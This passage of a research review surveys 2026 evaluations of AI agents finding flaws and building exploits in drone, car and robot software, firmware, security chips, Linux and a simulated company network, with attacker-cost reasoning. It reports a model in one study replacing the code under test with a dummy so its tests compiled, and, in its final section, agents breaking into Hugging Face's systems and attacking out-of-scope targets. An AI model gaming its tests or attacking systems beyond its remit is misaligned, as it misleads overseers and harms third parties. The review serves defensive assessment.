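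DJI fixed the main flaw with automatic patches on 8 and 10 February. DroneXL reports that, shortly before Azdoufal demonstrated that thousands of vacuums were still visible, DJI told The Verge it had fixed the flaw. The first patch had not reached all of DJI's servers. A partial fix in the cloud can leave a whole fleet exposed while the maker believes the problem is solved.

### Drones, cars and a simulated factory

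Other assessments in 2026 gave AI more independence but tested only software or simulated machines. In *Mission (Im)Possible*, Liang, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for subtle mistakes in PX4 and ArduPilot, two widely used open-source drone autopilots. One AI agent read the code and proposed flaws, a second wrote tests and ran them on a simulated drone, and a third checked whether the flight log showed the predicted fault.

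The first agent proposed 428 flaws. The system dropped 235 because testing them required particular hardware, and it tested the other 193. It reported 147 as likely flaws, and two human experts confirmed 107 of those (73%). Two pairs were duplicates, which left 105 distinct, previously unreported flaws.

Some of these flaws could be dangerous. In one, the operator adds a no-fly zone across a route the drone has already accepted, and the drone flies into the zone anyway. In another, the drone shows that it has paused but continues towards its next waypoint. But these flaws do not help an outsider take over a drone. The test commands came from the position of the drone's ground station, and an attacker with that much access could usually just order the drone to fly elsewhere. The results are good evidence that AI can find unknown flaws in robot software, but weak evidence that it can use them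 to gain control.

The system also relied on a lot of human preparation. In a small trial, the researchers gave four models an example flaw to find. GPT-5.4 found it in all three attempts when given hand-picked pieces of code, but none of the models found it when given the full source files. The researchers therefore built a tool that traces each command through the autopilot and gives the agent only the relevant code. They also wrote a simplified interface for the simulator. Someone attacking a commercial robot would need to prepare something similar, often without the source code.

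On 50 sampled flaws, the testing agent produced a valid test on the first attempt in 72% of cases and within three attempts in 92%. If each attempt had an independent 72% chance of success, the second figure would be about 98%. Repeated attempts helped less than that because some cases were harder than others.

In *LLM-Assisted Dynamic Threat Analysis for Attacker-Reachable Software Weaknesses in Autonomous Vehicles*, Haque, Dasgupta and colleagues (2026) attempted something similar on Autoware, an open-source system for self-driving cars, but confirmed no flaws. Conventional analysis identified places in the code where outside data might cause harm. Two openly available AI models then wrote programs to test 740 of these places by fuzzing, or feeding software large numbers of unusual inputs to make it fail.

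Most of the work stalled before the fuzzing began. The better model's programs compiled on the first attempt 64% of the time, and the other model's only 6%. About 80% of the first failures came from connecting the test program to the rest of Autoware, not from errors in the program's logic. When the researchers sent back the error messages, the better model eventually got all its programs to compile, but only by replacing the code under test with a dummy version. All 37 crashes in the study came from a dummy, so they are not evidence of flaws in Autoware itself. The researchers rightly conclude that the lack of crashes in Autoware's own code reflects the difficulty of building the tests and does not show that Autoware is safe.

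The two studies used different models and different harnesses, so their outcomes do not show which mattered more. Liang and colleagues used GPT-5.4 for the main work and gave it a purpose-built test interface. Haque and colleagues used models that run on local computers and asked them to connect each test to a very complicated system. An attacker with a strong model and a good harness would have both advantages.

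Petrovic, Jeddou and colleagues (2026), in *CyberLLM*, tested a defensive system on nine programs that they wrote to resemble the software in car control units and planted with 47 flaws. Fixed rules found 34% of the flaws, and adding AI raised this to about 70%, with no false alarms on clean comparison code. This shows that AI can recognise many known kinds of mistake in automotive code, but planted flaws may be easier to find than those in a real car.

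Somma, Großpointner and colleagues (2026), in *Environment-Grounded Multi-Agent Workflow for Autonomous Penetration Testing*, built a small simulated factory with robot communication systems, an industrial controller and a robot arm. Their AI agents had to find the machines on the network, identify the robots' communication system and read a message from it, and they succeeded in all five runs. The task was easy because the communication system did not require a login, and the task did not involve moving the arm. Five runs are also so few that a system with a success rate of only 55% would succeed in all of them about one time in 20.

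### How independently the AI worked

The table places each assessment on the three degrees of autonomy, counting only the part of an attack that it covered.

| Assessment | Target | What people did | Degree of autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues | Three real robots and their cloud services | Chose the robots, guided the tests and intervened for safety | Middle |
| DJI Romo | Real vacuums through DJI's servers | Set the goal, obtained the token and connected the app | Lowest |
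| Liang and colleagues | Drone autopilots in simulation | Built specialised tools beforehand and checked the results | Highest for finding flaws, with much help in advance |
| Haque and colleagues | Self-driving software | Built the process that selected the code and ran the tests | Highest for writing tests, but with no confirmed flaw |
| Petrovic and colleagues | Car software with planted flaws | Wrote the test code and the fixed rules | Highest for detection, on a prepared test |
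| Somma and colleagues | Simulated factory network | Chose the network and switched the agents from scanning to attack | Middle |

None of these assessments used the highest degree of AI autonomy on a real robot. The CAI study comes closest, but its place in the table is uncertain because there is no record of what the operator contributed. People may have done much of the work on the exoskeleton. On the mower, CAI mostly had to scan a network, open an unprotected service, read a stored password and try a default login, which a capable agent could plausibly have done alone.

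## Tests of AI at finding unknown flaws in firmware

Most of the serious flaws reported in the robot assessments were ones that an agent can find from outside the robot. Finding memory errors and other subtle mistakes usually requires reading the firmware. The best evidence that AI can find such mistakes comes from tests on routers, small embedded devices, security chips and servers.

A fair test uses flaws that weren't described in the model's training data. Practice firmware such as IoTGoat contains deliberate, documented flaws, so the training data may include the answers. Researchers can instead run the model on real firmware and have experts check its findings, or test it on flaws that developers fixed after its training ended.

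### Why firmware is hard to search

Firmware can be as large as desktop software. Binarly (2026), a firmware security company, converted several programs from machine code back into the programming language C and counted the lines. A laptop's start-up firmware came to 7.1 million lines, compared with 6.5 million for a standard build of the Linux kernel and 183,000 for the database program SQLite. The conversion doesn't reproduce the developers' original lines, so the comparison is more reliable than the totals.

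One firmware image can also contain hundreds or thousands of files, including programs, scripts, settings and web pages, according to Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) in *LLMs as Firmware Experts*. These files depend on each other in undocumented ways. A flaw may exist only in a combination, such as a badly chosen setting in one file and a poorly written login routine in another.

Without the maker's source code, an analyst normally works with a decompiler, a tool that reconstructs approximate source code from machine code. The reconstructed code usually lacks the original names and often gets data types wrong. *No, Your Tools Are Not Enough* (Bajaj, Shoshitaishvili and colleagues, 2026) found that language models were not effective on the machine code of Windows drivers until a decompiler had converted it. Correct data types also cut the number of false reports considerably. In one test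 on an Apple driver, the decompiler happened not to be running, but the agent listed the raw processor instructions with a simpler tool and still found problems.

Confirming a suspected flaw can be harder than finding it. An analyst can test an ordinary program by running it on a laptop, but firmware depends on particular chips, sensors and radios, and different devices use different processors. The analyst therefore needs either the device itself or an emulator, which is software that imitates the hardware. Bajaj and colleagues point out that emulators take a lot of work to build, while tests on physical devices are slow and require access to the device.

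Without confirmation, false alarms can easily outnumber real flaws. Rumman, Islam and Rahman (2026), in *Cross-Corpus Evaluation of Generalizable Vulnerability Detection in IoT Firmware*, trained fairly small language models to label source code from connected devices as vulnerable or safe. With a false-alarm rate of 0.5%, their model missed 21% of the flaws, compared with 71% for a conventional analysis tool. In a firmware image with 20,000 functions, ten of them flawed, the model would correctly flag about eight and wrongly flag about 100. To do better, an agent has to gather more evidence about each function it suspects.

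### How an agent works through an image

An agent begins by unpacking the firmware image into its files, which fails if the maker has encrypted the image and the agent has no key. It then looks for code that the maker did not write. Firmware often includes open-source software for networking or Bluetooth, sometimes in an old version that lacks later fixes.

Open-source code in firmware makes an agent's search easier. Bajaj and colleagues had their agents identify the open-source projects in a firmware image and check whether published flaws were still present. The agents then read the projects' public source code for unknown flaws and checked whether the device contained the faulty code and could reach it while running. When the researchers skipped these steps and just asked for flaws, the agents produced guesses that were hard to confirm and often wrong.

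To find flaws in the maker's own programs, the agent has to trace data from a point that an outsider controls to an operation that could do harm. Suppose a device's settings page lets the user enter a name. The agent finds the program that receives the name and traces the name through the program's functions. If the program passes the name to the operating system as part of a command without checking it, someone could type a command instead of a name. UniPwn exploited this kind of mistake in Unitree's Wi-Fi setup.

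Conventional tools also trace data like this, but they follow a fixed procedure. An agent can read a script, notice that it starts another program, and examine that program next. Finally, it should try to trigger the flaw in an emulator or on the device.

### FirmHive and its 1,802 alerts

Zhang and colleagues built FirmHive, a harness that splits the search among many agents. An agent that examines a folder can create more agents for the subfolders and files that look worth checking. An agent that examines a program can create others to follow data through individual functions. Each agent has a small task and at most 30 steps, because a single agent that works through a whole firmware image tends to lose facts it found earlier. The agents save their findings in a shared store, where other agents can look them up.

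The researchers ran FirmHive with DeepSeek-v3.1, an openly available model, on a public collection of real firmware images. They told it to find complete paths from untrusted input to a dangerous operation, and wrote no rules for particular devices. FirmHive raised 1,802 alerts, compared with 1,109 from Mango and 644 from SaTC, two conventional tools for analysing firmware.

FirmHive raised more alerts than Mango mainly because it searched for more kinds of flaw. Mango looks for two kinds of flaw in compiled programs, and FirmHive raised 1,206 alerts for these, only 9% more than Mango. FirmHive's other 596 alerts were for flaws Mango doesn't look for, including login bypasses on a device's web pages.

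The study's abstract describes all 1,802 alerts as vulnerabilities, but a manual check of a random sample suggests that fewer are real. Of 200 alerts that FirmHive had accepted as real, 142 were real, 42 were false alarms, and 16 fell into neither group. At that rate, about 1,280 of the 1,802 would be real. Of 100 alerts that FirmHive had dismissed, 26 were real.

The researchers counted a flaw as real if someone with legitimate access to the device could exploit it, such as a person on its Wi-Fi network with a valid login. An outsider would also need a way past the login, though several of the robot takeovers show that a login may not keep attackers out. The total does not separate new flaws from known ones, and many are probably not new because earlier tools had already searched the same firmware images.

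Zhang and colleagues compared FirmHive with other software and not with people, so their results don't support their conclusion that it approaches the ability of experienced firmware experts. Still, FirmHive found many real flaws in real firmware images with very little human guidance, using a model that is now more than a year old. This makes theirs the most relevant of these studies to closed robot firmware.

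### What people did in tests on small devices

Bajaj and colleagues went beyond manual code review by having agents check suspected flaws against how devices behaved. They used GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, general-purpose models that newer ones have since overtaken, on small but real firmware for embedded devices. They have not named the products or described the flaws because the manufacturers have not finished fixing them. They do not report how many of the firmware findings were real and how many were false, so readers cannot calculate a success rate.

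The researchers required the agent to write a plan for testing each suspected flaw. Some plans needed a person to install tools or run commands. One agent asked the researchers to buy a Bluetooth sniffer, which records nearby Bluetooth traffic, and recommended specific brands and models. A person also had to handle the Bluetooth hardware so that the agent could load the sniffer software.

Recorded traffic led an agent to withdraw at least one mistaken report. The agent had found blank encryption keys in the firmware and reported that the device's Bluetooth encryption was worthless. The recording showed that the device didn't encrypt this traffic at all, and that its settings never activated the code with the blank keys. Unencrypted traffic can also be a weakness, but an exploit built around the blank keys would have failed.

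The researchers conclude that such tests still require humans. That was true in their experiments, but much of the human work did not require expertise. Anyone with some money can buy a sniffer and plug it in, and a harness can require the agent to test every suspicion. Building an emulator, or connecting a device so that an agent can test it, takes more skill and would be a serious obstacle for an attacker who knows little about security.

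Testing also doesn't remove every false alarm. In the same researchers' work on about 25 web applications, agents reported more than 200 flaws and confirmed them by attacking local copies, but many were still false positives. Some attacks worked only because the test copy differed from the real system, and others showed behaviour that the application's owner intended. Tests on an emulated robot could produce false positives in the same way.

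### Security chips with open source code

Testing is easier when developers publish both their source code and a simulation of the hardware. *MJOLNIR* (MacDonald, Lundin and colleagues, 2026) used such projects to study roots of trust. A root of trust is a chip, or part of one, that checks whether a device's other firmware is genuine before letting it start. Robots that accept only signed firmware depend on these checks, so a flaw in a root of trust could let an attacker get around them. Many cheap robots have no such protection.

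The researchers searched six targets with about 72,000 lines of firmware and chip design code. The code came from Caliptra, a design for data-centre chips; OpenTitan, which ships in Chromebooks; and OpenPRoT, which protects the firmware of server components.

Their harness, Mjolnir, gives each file to an agent that proposes possible flaws. A second agent merges duplicates, and a sceptical reviewer rejects any proposed flaw that the code does not support. Another agent then tries to trigger each remaining flaw in the project's own test environment. This agent is not allowed to alter or replace the code it is testing, which a model did in Haque and colleagues' tests of self-driving software.

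Many of these flaws never cause a crash. Caliptra's firmware, for example, once accepted certain commands without checking whether the sender was allowed to issue them, which could give an unprivileged program direct access to memory. The robot takeovers also involved missing checks, but this one was deep inside the device, where an external scan wouldn't find it.

To recognise such a flaw, an agent must know who is allowed to do what. The researchers therefore gave Mjolnir a description, up to 90 lines long, of each project's security rules. Reviewers judged 100% of its findings on Caliptra's main firmware to be real when it had this description, and 76% when it did not.

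The table gives results for that firmware, with three runs of each set-up.

| Set-up | Average findings per run | Judged real | Cost per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mjolnir with Gemini 3.8 Flash | 8 | 24 of 24 | $180 |
| Mjolnir with Gemini 4 Argon | 22.7 | 10 of 12 sampled | $31 |
| Mjolnir with Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 1 | 3 of 3 | $8 |
| Simple agent with Gemini 3.8 Flash, one file at a time | 33 | 9 of 12 sampled | $5 |

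Mjolnir looks best for avoiding false alarms, which matters to maintainers who have to read every report. An attacker might prefer the simple agent. If its sample of 12 is representative, it produced about 25 real findings per run for $5, while Mjolnir, using the same model, produced eight for $180. The sample is small, though, and some of the 25 are probably duplicates because the simple agent has no step to merge them. The attacker would also have to sort the real findings from the false ones, but could do so by trying them.

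Maintainers confirmed 64 of Mjolnir's findings across all six targets as previously unknown security bugs. Some are duplicates, because 37 came from repeated runs on the same Caliptra firmware. The 24 of those from Gemini 3.8 Flash correspond to about 16 separate issues. The other 27 confirmed findings came from one scan of each remaining target. Those five scans cost $407, or about $15 per confirmed finding, and two of their 29 findings were false.

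Some of these bugs are missing safeguards that matter only if the attacker has some further ability, such as physically tampering with the chip. When more than one of Caliptra's own maintainers judged whether the same finding should count, they agreed only 51% of the time, which was no better than chance. One reviewer gave more weight to whether an attacker could exploit the bug on its own. The researchers settled the 26 disputes themselves and judged 20 of the findings real. Six of the 24 successes in the table's first row depend on those decisions.

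Mjolnir also missed many bugs. A separate test used 34 bugs that Caliptra's developers had fixed after the training data of both Gemini models ended. Mjolnir found 10 with Gemini 3.8 Flash and 17 with Gemini 4 Argon, while the best simple agents found 7 and 12. With Flash, Mjolnir's first agents spotted 18 of the bugs, but its reviewers dismissed eight of them. Both models did much better on the five bugs serious enough to have CVE numbers, with Flash finding four and Argon all five.

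Repeating the search can uncover more issues. Five runs with Flash found 25 different issues in Caliptra's main firmware, of which 16 appeared in only one run and three appeared in all five. An attacker who can afford repeated runs should therefore expect new findings for some time.

One attack on Caliptra's firmware worked on simulated hardware, but both maintainers rejected it because the real chip's design blocks the access the attack needs. Even a simulation published by the firmware's own developers cannot fully replace a test on the device.

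### An 18-year-old flaw in server firmware

AI at Google and Anthropic has since independently found the same flaw in EDK II, firmware code that is far more widely used, according to The Hacker News' *Google and Anthropic AI Found an 18-Year-Old UEFI Flaw* (2026). Most hardware makers use this open-source code to build UEFI firmware, the first software to run when a computer starts. The flaw is in the part that loads an operating system over a network. It dates from April 2008 and has a severity score of 9.5 out of 10.

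People had many chances to find the flaw before Anthropic's AI did. In *Anthropic's AI Found an 18-Year-Old Critical Flaw Hiding in Server Firmware*, Faisal (2026) relays Anthropic's statement that maintainers had revised the code four times, auditors had reviewed it and fuzzing projects had targeted it. The networking package that contained the flaw was also an obvious place to look, because researchers had disclosed nine other flaws in it in January 2024.

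Google found the flaw in May 2026 with a system built on its Gemini models. Before an engineer sees the results, the system compares possible findings, removes duplicates and tests whether an attacker could reach the faulty code. Google's team then built an exploit that disabled the firmware's signature checks. In the laboratory, the machine started an unsigned operating system even though Secure Boot, which is meant to prevent this, was still switched on.

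Anthropic found the flaw in early September with an unreleased research model. According to The Hacker News, the model worked from the code alone, without crash reports or testing tools. It also wrote a fix, tests for the fix and rules for detecting attacks. Anthropic's researchers checked this work before they sent the fix to EDK II's maintainers.

An attacker doesn't need a password to use the flaw, but must be able to send network messages to the machine during the short time it is booting from the network. Data centres use network booting to install and repair servers, and MadRobot's *An unreleased Anthropic AI found an 18-year-old hole in the firmware* (2026) adds that many servers try the network first when they power on. The attacker can reliably crash the machine, but must know its firmware version to run code on it. The most likely attacker is therefore someone who already has access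 to a data centre's internal network. A home robot normally boots from its own storage, so this flaw is of little use against one.

The fix could take months to reach machines in use, according to Anthropic's *Finding and fixing an 18-year-old vulnerability in server firmware* (2026). Developers added it to EDK II on 15 October 2026, but each hardware maker must put it into its own firmware and release an update for every model, and owners must install the updates. HPE lists fixed versions for its servers dated 11 to 13 November, about four weeks later, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Google and Anthropic AI models find 18-year-old EDK II flaw* (2026). The networking package had lacked a designated maintainer since mid-2023.

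The two discoveries came about four months apart, after the flaw had gone unreported for 18 years. This suggests that strong models can find such flaws repeatedly, and that an attacker with a similar model might have found this one too. The fix in EDK II came about five months after Google's discovery. The case provides no success rate, however, because the companies publicised a search that worked.

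### How much of this applies to closed robot firmware

Robot makers combine open-source software with their own programs. There is little reason to doubt that agents can find new flaws in the open-source parts. Experts have confirmed new flaws that agents found in server firmware, security chips and the drone autopilots that Liang and colleagues studied. One such flaw may affect robots from several makers, who may release fixes at different times. The attacker still has to check that a particular robot contains the faulty code and that outside data can reach that code.

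Whether agents can find flaws in the makers' own programs is less certain, because none of the studies in this section searched a robot's firmware. The closest evidence is FirmHive's work on firmware images from real devices. Bajaj and colleagues also found flaws in Windows and Apple drivers without the source code. Many robots run ordinary Linux, so the same methods should work on them. Today's best agents could probably find real flaws in a cheap robot's closed firmware if they could read it.

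The agents in these studies started with source code or with firmware that their tools could open. If an attacker could not break a robot's encryption or extract the firmware from its chip, an agent could not begin the search. Encryption would not protect the open-source parts in the same way, though, because an agent can study their code without the robot.

People checked findings in all of these studies, but an attacker could skip much of that work. Maintainers needed to know a report was correct before spending time on it, and Anthropic's staff needed to know a fix was safe. An attacker needs only one flaw that works, and can let the agent test possible flaws on a robot bought for the purpose. Someone would have to connect the robot so that the agent could send it data, observe the results and restart it after a crash. This setup may take some skill, but it would only have to be done once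 for each model of robot.

A remote attacker would also have to discard flaws that need a valid login, access to the right network or physical tampering, and the studies don't measure how many would be left.

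## Tests of AI at building exploits and completing whole attacks

Finding a flaw is only one part of an attack, so researchers also test AI on two other tasks. In some tests, an agent gets a description of a known flaw and must build a working exploit. In the longest tests, it starts on one machine and must cross a whole network using any flaws, passwords and insecure settings it finds. The best models improved greatly at all three tasks during 2026, but most published results concern servers, browsers, phones and office networks rather than robots.

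### Why success at one task does not imply success at the next

Suppose a program writes more data into a block of memory than the block can hold. An agent can show that this flaw is real just by making the program crash. To exploit it, the agent has to choose the excess data so that the program keeps running and does what the attacker wants. Modern systems make this harder by storing data at unpredictable addresses and by running risky programs in a sandbox, which limits what they can access. An attacker may then need one flaw to learn the addresses and another to get out of the sandbox.

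In early 2026, models were much better at finding flaws than at exploiting them. Anthropic tested this on flaws that Claude Opus 4.6 had found in Firefox's JavaScript engine, which runs programs in web pages. Opus 4.6 turned them into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. On the same test, Claude Mythos Preview built working exploits 181 times and got partway there another 29 times. These numbers count attempts, not different flaws. Both models worked on the same flaws, so Opus 4.6 didn't fail because the flaws couldn't be exploited.

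A model can also be good at exploits and poor at complete attacks. For *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, the security company Irregular worked with OpenAI to test GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that came before the GPT-6 series. The model's average success rate was 91% on short tasks that involved finding and exploiting flaws, but 28% on CyScenarioBench, a set of long attacks that require planning and recovery from mistakes. Its performance fell when it had to keep a long line of reasoning consistent or make quick decisions.

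An agent may complete an attack on a badly defended network by using stolen passwords and insecure settings, without building a new exploit. A completed network attack is therefore weak evidence that the same agent could break into a well-made device.

### Exploits for known flaws

OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, a version of its general-purpose model GPT-6 Astra with extra training for security work, on 5 November 2026. *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* (Shao, 2026) reports that only a small number of approved customers can use it at first.

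Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Cyber scored 48.5% on ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can exploit a specified flaw. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Cyber, scored 32.1%. OpenAI had introduced that model three months earlier in *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026). GPT-6 Cyber still failed about half the time, even though the test specified which flaw to use. Some of those failures may be weak evidence about its skill, because OpenAI describes the hardest ExploitGym tasks as "most difficult or impossible".

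OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, another test of building exploits for known flaws. OpenAI was concerned that the model might have seen some of the answers in training, so it built a new test from 20 serious flaws in V8, the JavaScript engine in Chrome. Developers had disclosed all 20 between June and August 2026. On the new test, Astra still got its own code to run much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it wrote far less text.

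During this test, Astra also found two unknown flaws in V8 and used them in an exploit chain. Researchers separate finding flaws from exploiting them so that they can measure each, but an agent in a real attack can go back to looking for flaws if the one it has doesn't give enough access.

### Nearly a thousand ways to get root on Linux

OpenAI's largest published test combined the two tasks and targeted the Linux kernel, the central part of the operating system, which controls what every other program may do. OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root* describes an automated process in which scout and analyst agents search the code for flaws. Later stages check that each flaw is real, assess whether an attacker could exploit it, and write a patch.

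The system reproduced 1,724 flaws and built working exploits for 948 of them, or 55%. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Cyber Model Found Ways to Attack Nearly 1,000 Linux Flaws* (2026) adds that the exploits used at least ten previously unknown techniques. Model usage for the run cost $1.2 million, and Kovacs (2026), in *AI Agents Got Root on Linux via 948 Kernel Flaws*, puts the average at about $1,280 per exploited flaw. This excludes the pay of the people who designed the process.

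Some of these flaws were not zero-days. Fadilpašić (2026), in *OpenAI says its cyber model found and patched nearly 1000 Linux kernel flaws*, reports that people were already discussing a third of them in public. If that share applies to the 948, about 630 had not been publicly discussed, still a very large number for a program that so many experts examine.

With the same harness, GPT-5.6 Sol exploited 166 Linux flaws, so GPT-6 Cyber exploited almost six times as many. Since the software around the models didn't change, this is a good measure of how much a new model can add by itself. It doesn't show whether the newer model improved more at finding flaws or at exploiting them, since the older model may have exploited fewer partly because it found fewer.

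All 948 are local privilege-escalation flaws. An attacker who can already run a program on the machine can use one to get root access, but cannot use it to break in from outside. An exploit for one of these flaws is therefore one link in an exploit chain, usually the last.

Browser flaws can supply an earlier link in an attack, because a browser runs code from any website its user visits. GPT-6 Cyber found 81 unknown flaws in Firefox that Mozilla, the browser's maker, rated as high severity. It also showed that 30 known flaws were more serious than people had thought. For the 81 new flaws, Bot Mutiny describes evidence and reproducible tests, which prove that a flaw exists but may stop well short of taking over a computer. The Firefox results are therefore strong evidence that the model can find flaws, but weaker evidence that it can exploit them.

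### FrontierCyber's real products

Irregular built FrontierCyber to test agents on current, off-the-shelf software and hardware. Nobody plants a flaw or tells the agent where to look. The agent gets an objective that Irregular can check, such as running commands on a database server, and every run starts from the same configuration. The agent may use a known flaw if the product still has it, so a solved challenge doesn't always involve a zero-day.

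Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges (38%), compared with 34 (15%) for GPT-5.6 Sol.

| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

Astra did better on the Hard challenges than on the Medium ones, and GPT-5.6 Sol did about equally well on Easy, Medium and Hard. Irregular's difficulty estimates, made before the runs, seem to be a poor guide to what is difficult for these models. The complete failure on Elite challenges suggests a real barrier, but the difficulty bands are not evenly spaced, so they can't show how far the models are from overcoming it.

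Irregular has said that it reports each model's success rate with the strongest harness for that model, so these results are closer to what a well-prepared attacker could achieve than to a typical first try. In Irregular's earlier assessment, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 19 of 197 challenges, or 10%. Because the set of challenges changes, only scores from the same version of the test are comparable.

Astra's successes vary in how useful they would be to a real attacker. In a widely used open-source database system, Astra found a memory error and built an exploit that ran its own code on the server. The flaw was present in the latest release, and an attacker would need only network access to the server. Astra also took control of the JavaScript engine of a common browser, but Irregular had switched off the browser's sandbox, so a real attacker would need another exploit to escape the sandbox.

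The third success was on an up-to-date mobile device. Astra took apart the relevant system software and found that an app with permission to read text messages could also change or delete them. It practised on its own databases before altering the target message. The flaw was a missing check on what a program may do, similar to those in the robot takeovers, but Astra had to search a phone's internal software to find it.

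Irregular concludes that Astra could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, but that its abilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets".

### Zero Energy, a defended company network

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, got a different result with a cyber range. Its earlier range, The Last Ones, is the small, weakly defended company network where Claude Mythos Preview completed the 32-step attack mentioned above. AISI reported in April 2026 that no model had done so before. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that the first version of Mythos Preview succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts, as did OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and that a newer version succeeded in 6. With so few attempts, chance could easily explain the difference. The newer version also completed a separate industrial range.

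AISI then built harder ranges. Its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) describes the hardest so far, Zero Energy, which has stronger defences than The Last Ones and no deliberately planted way in. GPT-6 Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, solved it in every completed run without human help, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

The range simulates a company that does sensitive research, with separate groups of Windows machines and accounts for corporate work, management and research. Its defences include a dedicated workstation for administrators, signed or encrypted internal traffic, and software on the machines that monitors for attacks, according to *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026). The US security company SpecterOps helped build the range, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre helped review its design.

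Each agent started on a machine with network access but no account on the company's Windows systems. Its only instruction was to gain administrator control of the research machines. The agents studied how the services communicated, "formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them", and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this kind of behaviour in its earlier ranges.

GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, while GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429. Both amounts are probably less than a company would pay a professional tester for one day, so cost would be little obstacle to an attacker with access to these models.

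Several features of the range made the attack easier:

- Nobody responded to alarms, neither people nor a defensive AI.
- AISI had turned off some Windows protections, including one that guards stored login secrets, because they did not work well in the simulation.
- The machines lacked security fixes from September 2026 onwards.
- A mistake in the range's router let the agents pass off their traffic as internal, so they could reach protected services without first hacking the machines that face the outside.

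AISI had also switched off the safeguards that normally make the models refuse such work. The result therefore shows what the models are capable of, which may be more than an ordinary customer could get them to do.

Zero Energy may have been harder than a real company in other ways, because it had no forgotten old systems and no employees for an agent to trick. Zorz also reports that AISI thinks a better harness, a bigger budget or some human guidance could improve the results. On balance, the results probably overstate how well an agent would do against a company with an alert security team, but many companies don't have one.

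### Why the two tests seem to disagree

GPT-6 Astra beat a hardened network in one test but no fully hardened target in the other, FrontierCyber. Since the same model took part in both, a stronger model can't explain the different results, but the tests also differ in other ways.

| | FrontierCyber | Zero Energy |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Individual real products | A simulated company network |
| Defences | Normally those the product ships with, though one browser challenge had no sandbox | Careful configuration and automatic protection, with some Windows features off |
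| Budget | No figures in Irregular's assessments | Median of 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra |
| Harness | The strongest for each model | AISI thinks a better one could improve results |
| Active defenders | None described | None |

The difference between a product and a network probably matters most. An agent attacking a hardened phone or browser has to get through defences, often several in a row, that the manufacturer has improved for years. A network offers many more possible routes, because an administrator might have misconfigured any machine, account or connection, and the agent needs only one combination that works. In Zero Energy, the agent found some routes that AISI had not planned, including one that used the router mistake.

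The size of the budget may matter too. An agent that spends 43 hours on one network can try many approaches, and nobody in Zero Energy blocked it after a failed attempt. Without comparable figures from Irregular, it is unclear how much the budget mattered, or whether Astra would have solved some of the Elite challenges with more time.

Neither result shows how agents would cope with people who notice an attack and respond, and Irregular's shorter tasks give a reason to doubt that they would do as well. On tasks that require an agent to avoid detection, Astra succeeded 52% of the time and the older GPT-5.6 Sol 51%. On the long CyScenarioBench attacks, Astra averaged 59%, more than double GPT-5.6 Sol's 27%. On this evidence, models have become much better at getting through a network but no better at avoiding detection.

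OpenAI uses "hardened" in a third sense in its own tests. In assessments led by experts, Astra built an exploit chain that broke out of a hardened browser and ran commands on the computer when the browser opened a file. It also combined several flaws in a hardened operating system to get from an ordinary account to root. OpenAI doesn't name the products or describe their settings, so these results don't necessarily contradict Irregular's statement. But they make it risky to conclude from FrontierCyber that AI can't exploit hardened products.

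### What the "Critical" rating covers

In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out a "Critical" level of cyber capability in Astra. By 1 September, OpenAI had concluded that Astra was its first model to meet that threshold. GPT-6 Cyber received the same rating in November, while GPT-5.6 Cyber had been at the level below, "High".

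A model reaches "Critical" if it meets either of two conditions. The first is that it can find flaws and build "functional zero-day exploits of all severity levels" for "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human intervention. The second, quoted earlier, is that it can devise and carry out new kinds of complete attack against hardened targets, given only a general goal.

The published tests support some parts of the condition on zero-days better than others. The Linux run is good evidence for the parts about working exploits, a critical real-world system and a high degree of autonomy. But Linux is only one system, and a third of the flaws were already under public discussion. The case for "many" systems also depends on the browser, operating-system, database and mobile results, which are from GPT-6 Astra, the model on which GPT-6 Cyber is built. "Hardened" has the weakest support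 because OpenAI's expert-led tests and Irregular's conclusion conflict.

OpenAI's wording also leaves unclear how much people intervened. In its plain-language summary, OpenAI writes that Astra can work without a person "guiding each step". This is a weaker claim than working without any human intervention, because it allows for other kinds of help. The experts who led the browser and operating-system tests may have given some.

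Zero Energy is the best public evidence for the condition on complete attacks. The agents received only a goal, invented techniques and finished the attack on their own. AISI published the result, which covers GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, three months after OpenAI's decision. The range had missing patches, disabled protections and no defenders, so whether it was hardened enough is a matter of judgement.

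The rating is a decision about when to add safeguards, and it looks reasonable as a precaution, because a company that waited for proof of every detail would act too late. It doesn't mean that the model can break into any hardened system. It also gives no reason to expect success on a robot's firmware, because none of the published evidence for the rating involves robot firmware.

### Whether models stay within authorised scope

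A capable agent may attack systems that its user never meant it to touch. OpenAI tested several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, with reduced refusals. It later confirmed that agents working on ExploitGym during these tests had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

OpenAI then built a test around the hardest ExploitGym tasks, placing tempting targets in the surrounding security systems that a model could try to attack instead of doing its assigned task. Without production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack these targets in 56% of tests, while GPT-6 Astra never did and still solved some of the tasks legitimately. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* lists staying within the scope set by researchers as one aim of GPT-6 Cyber's training.

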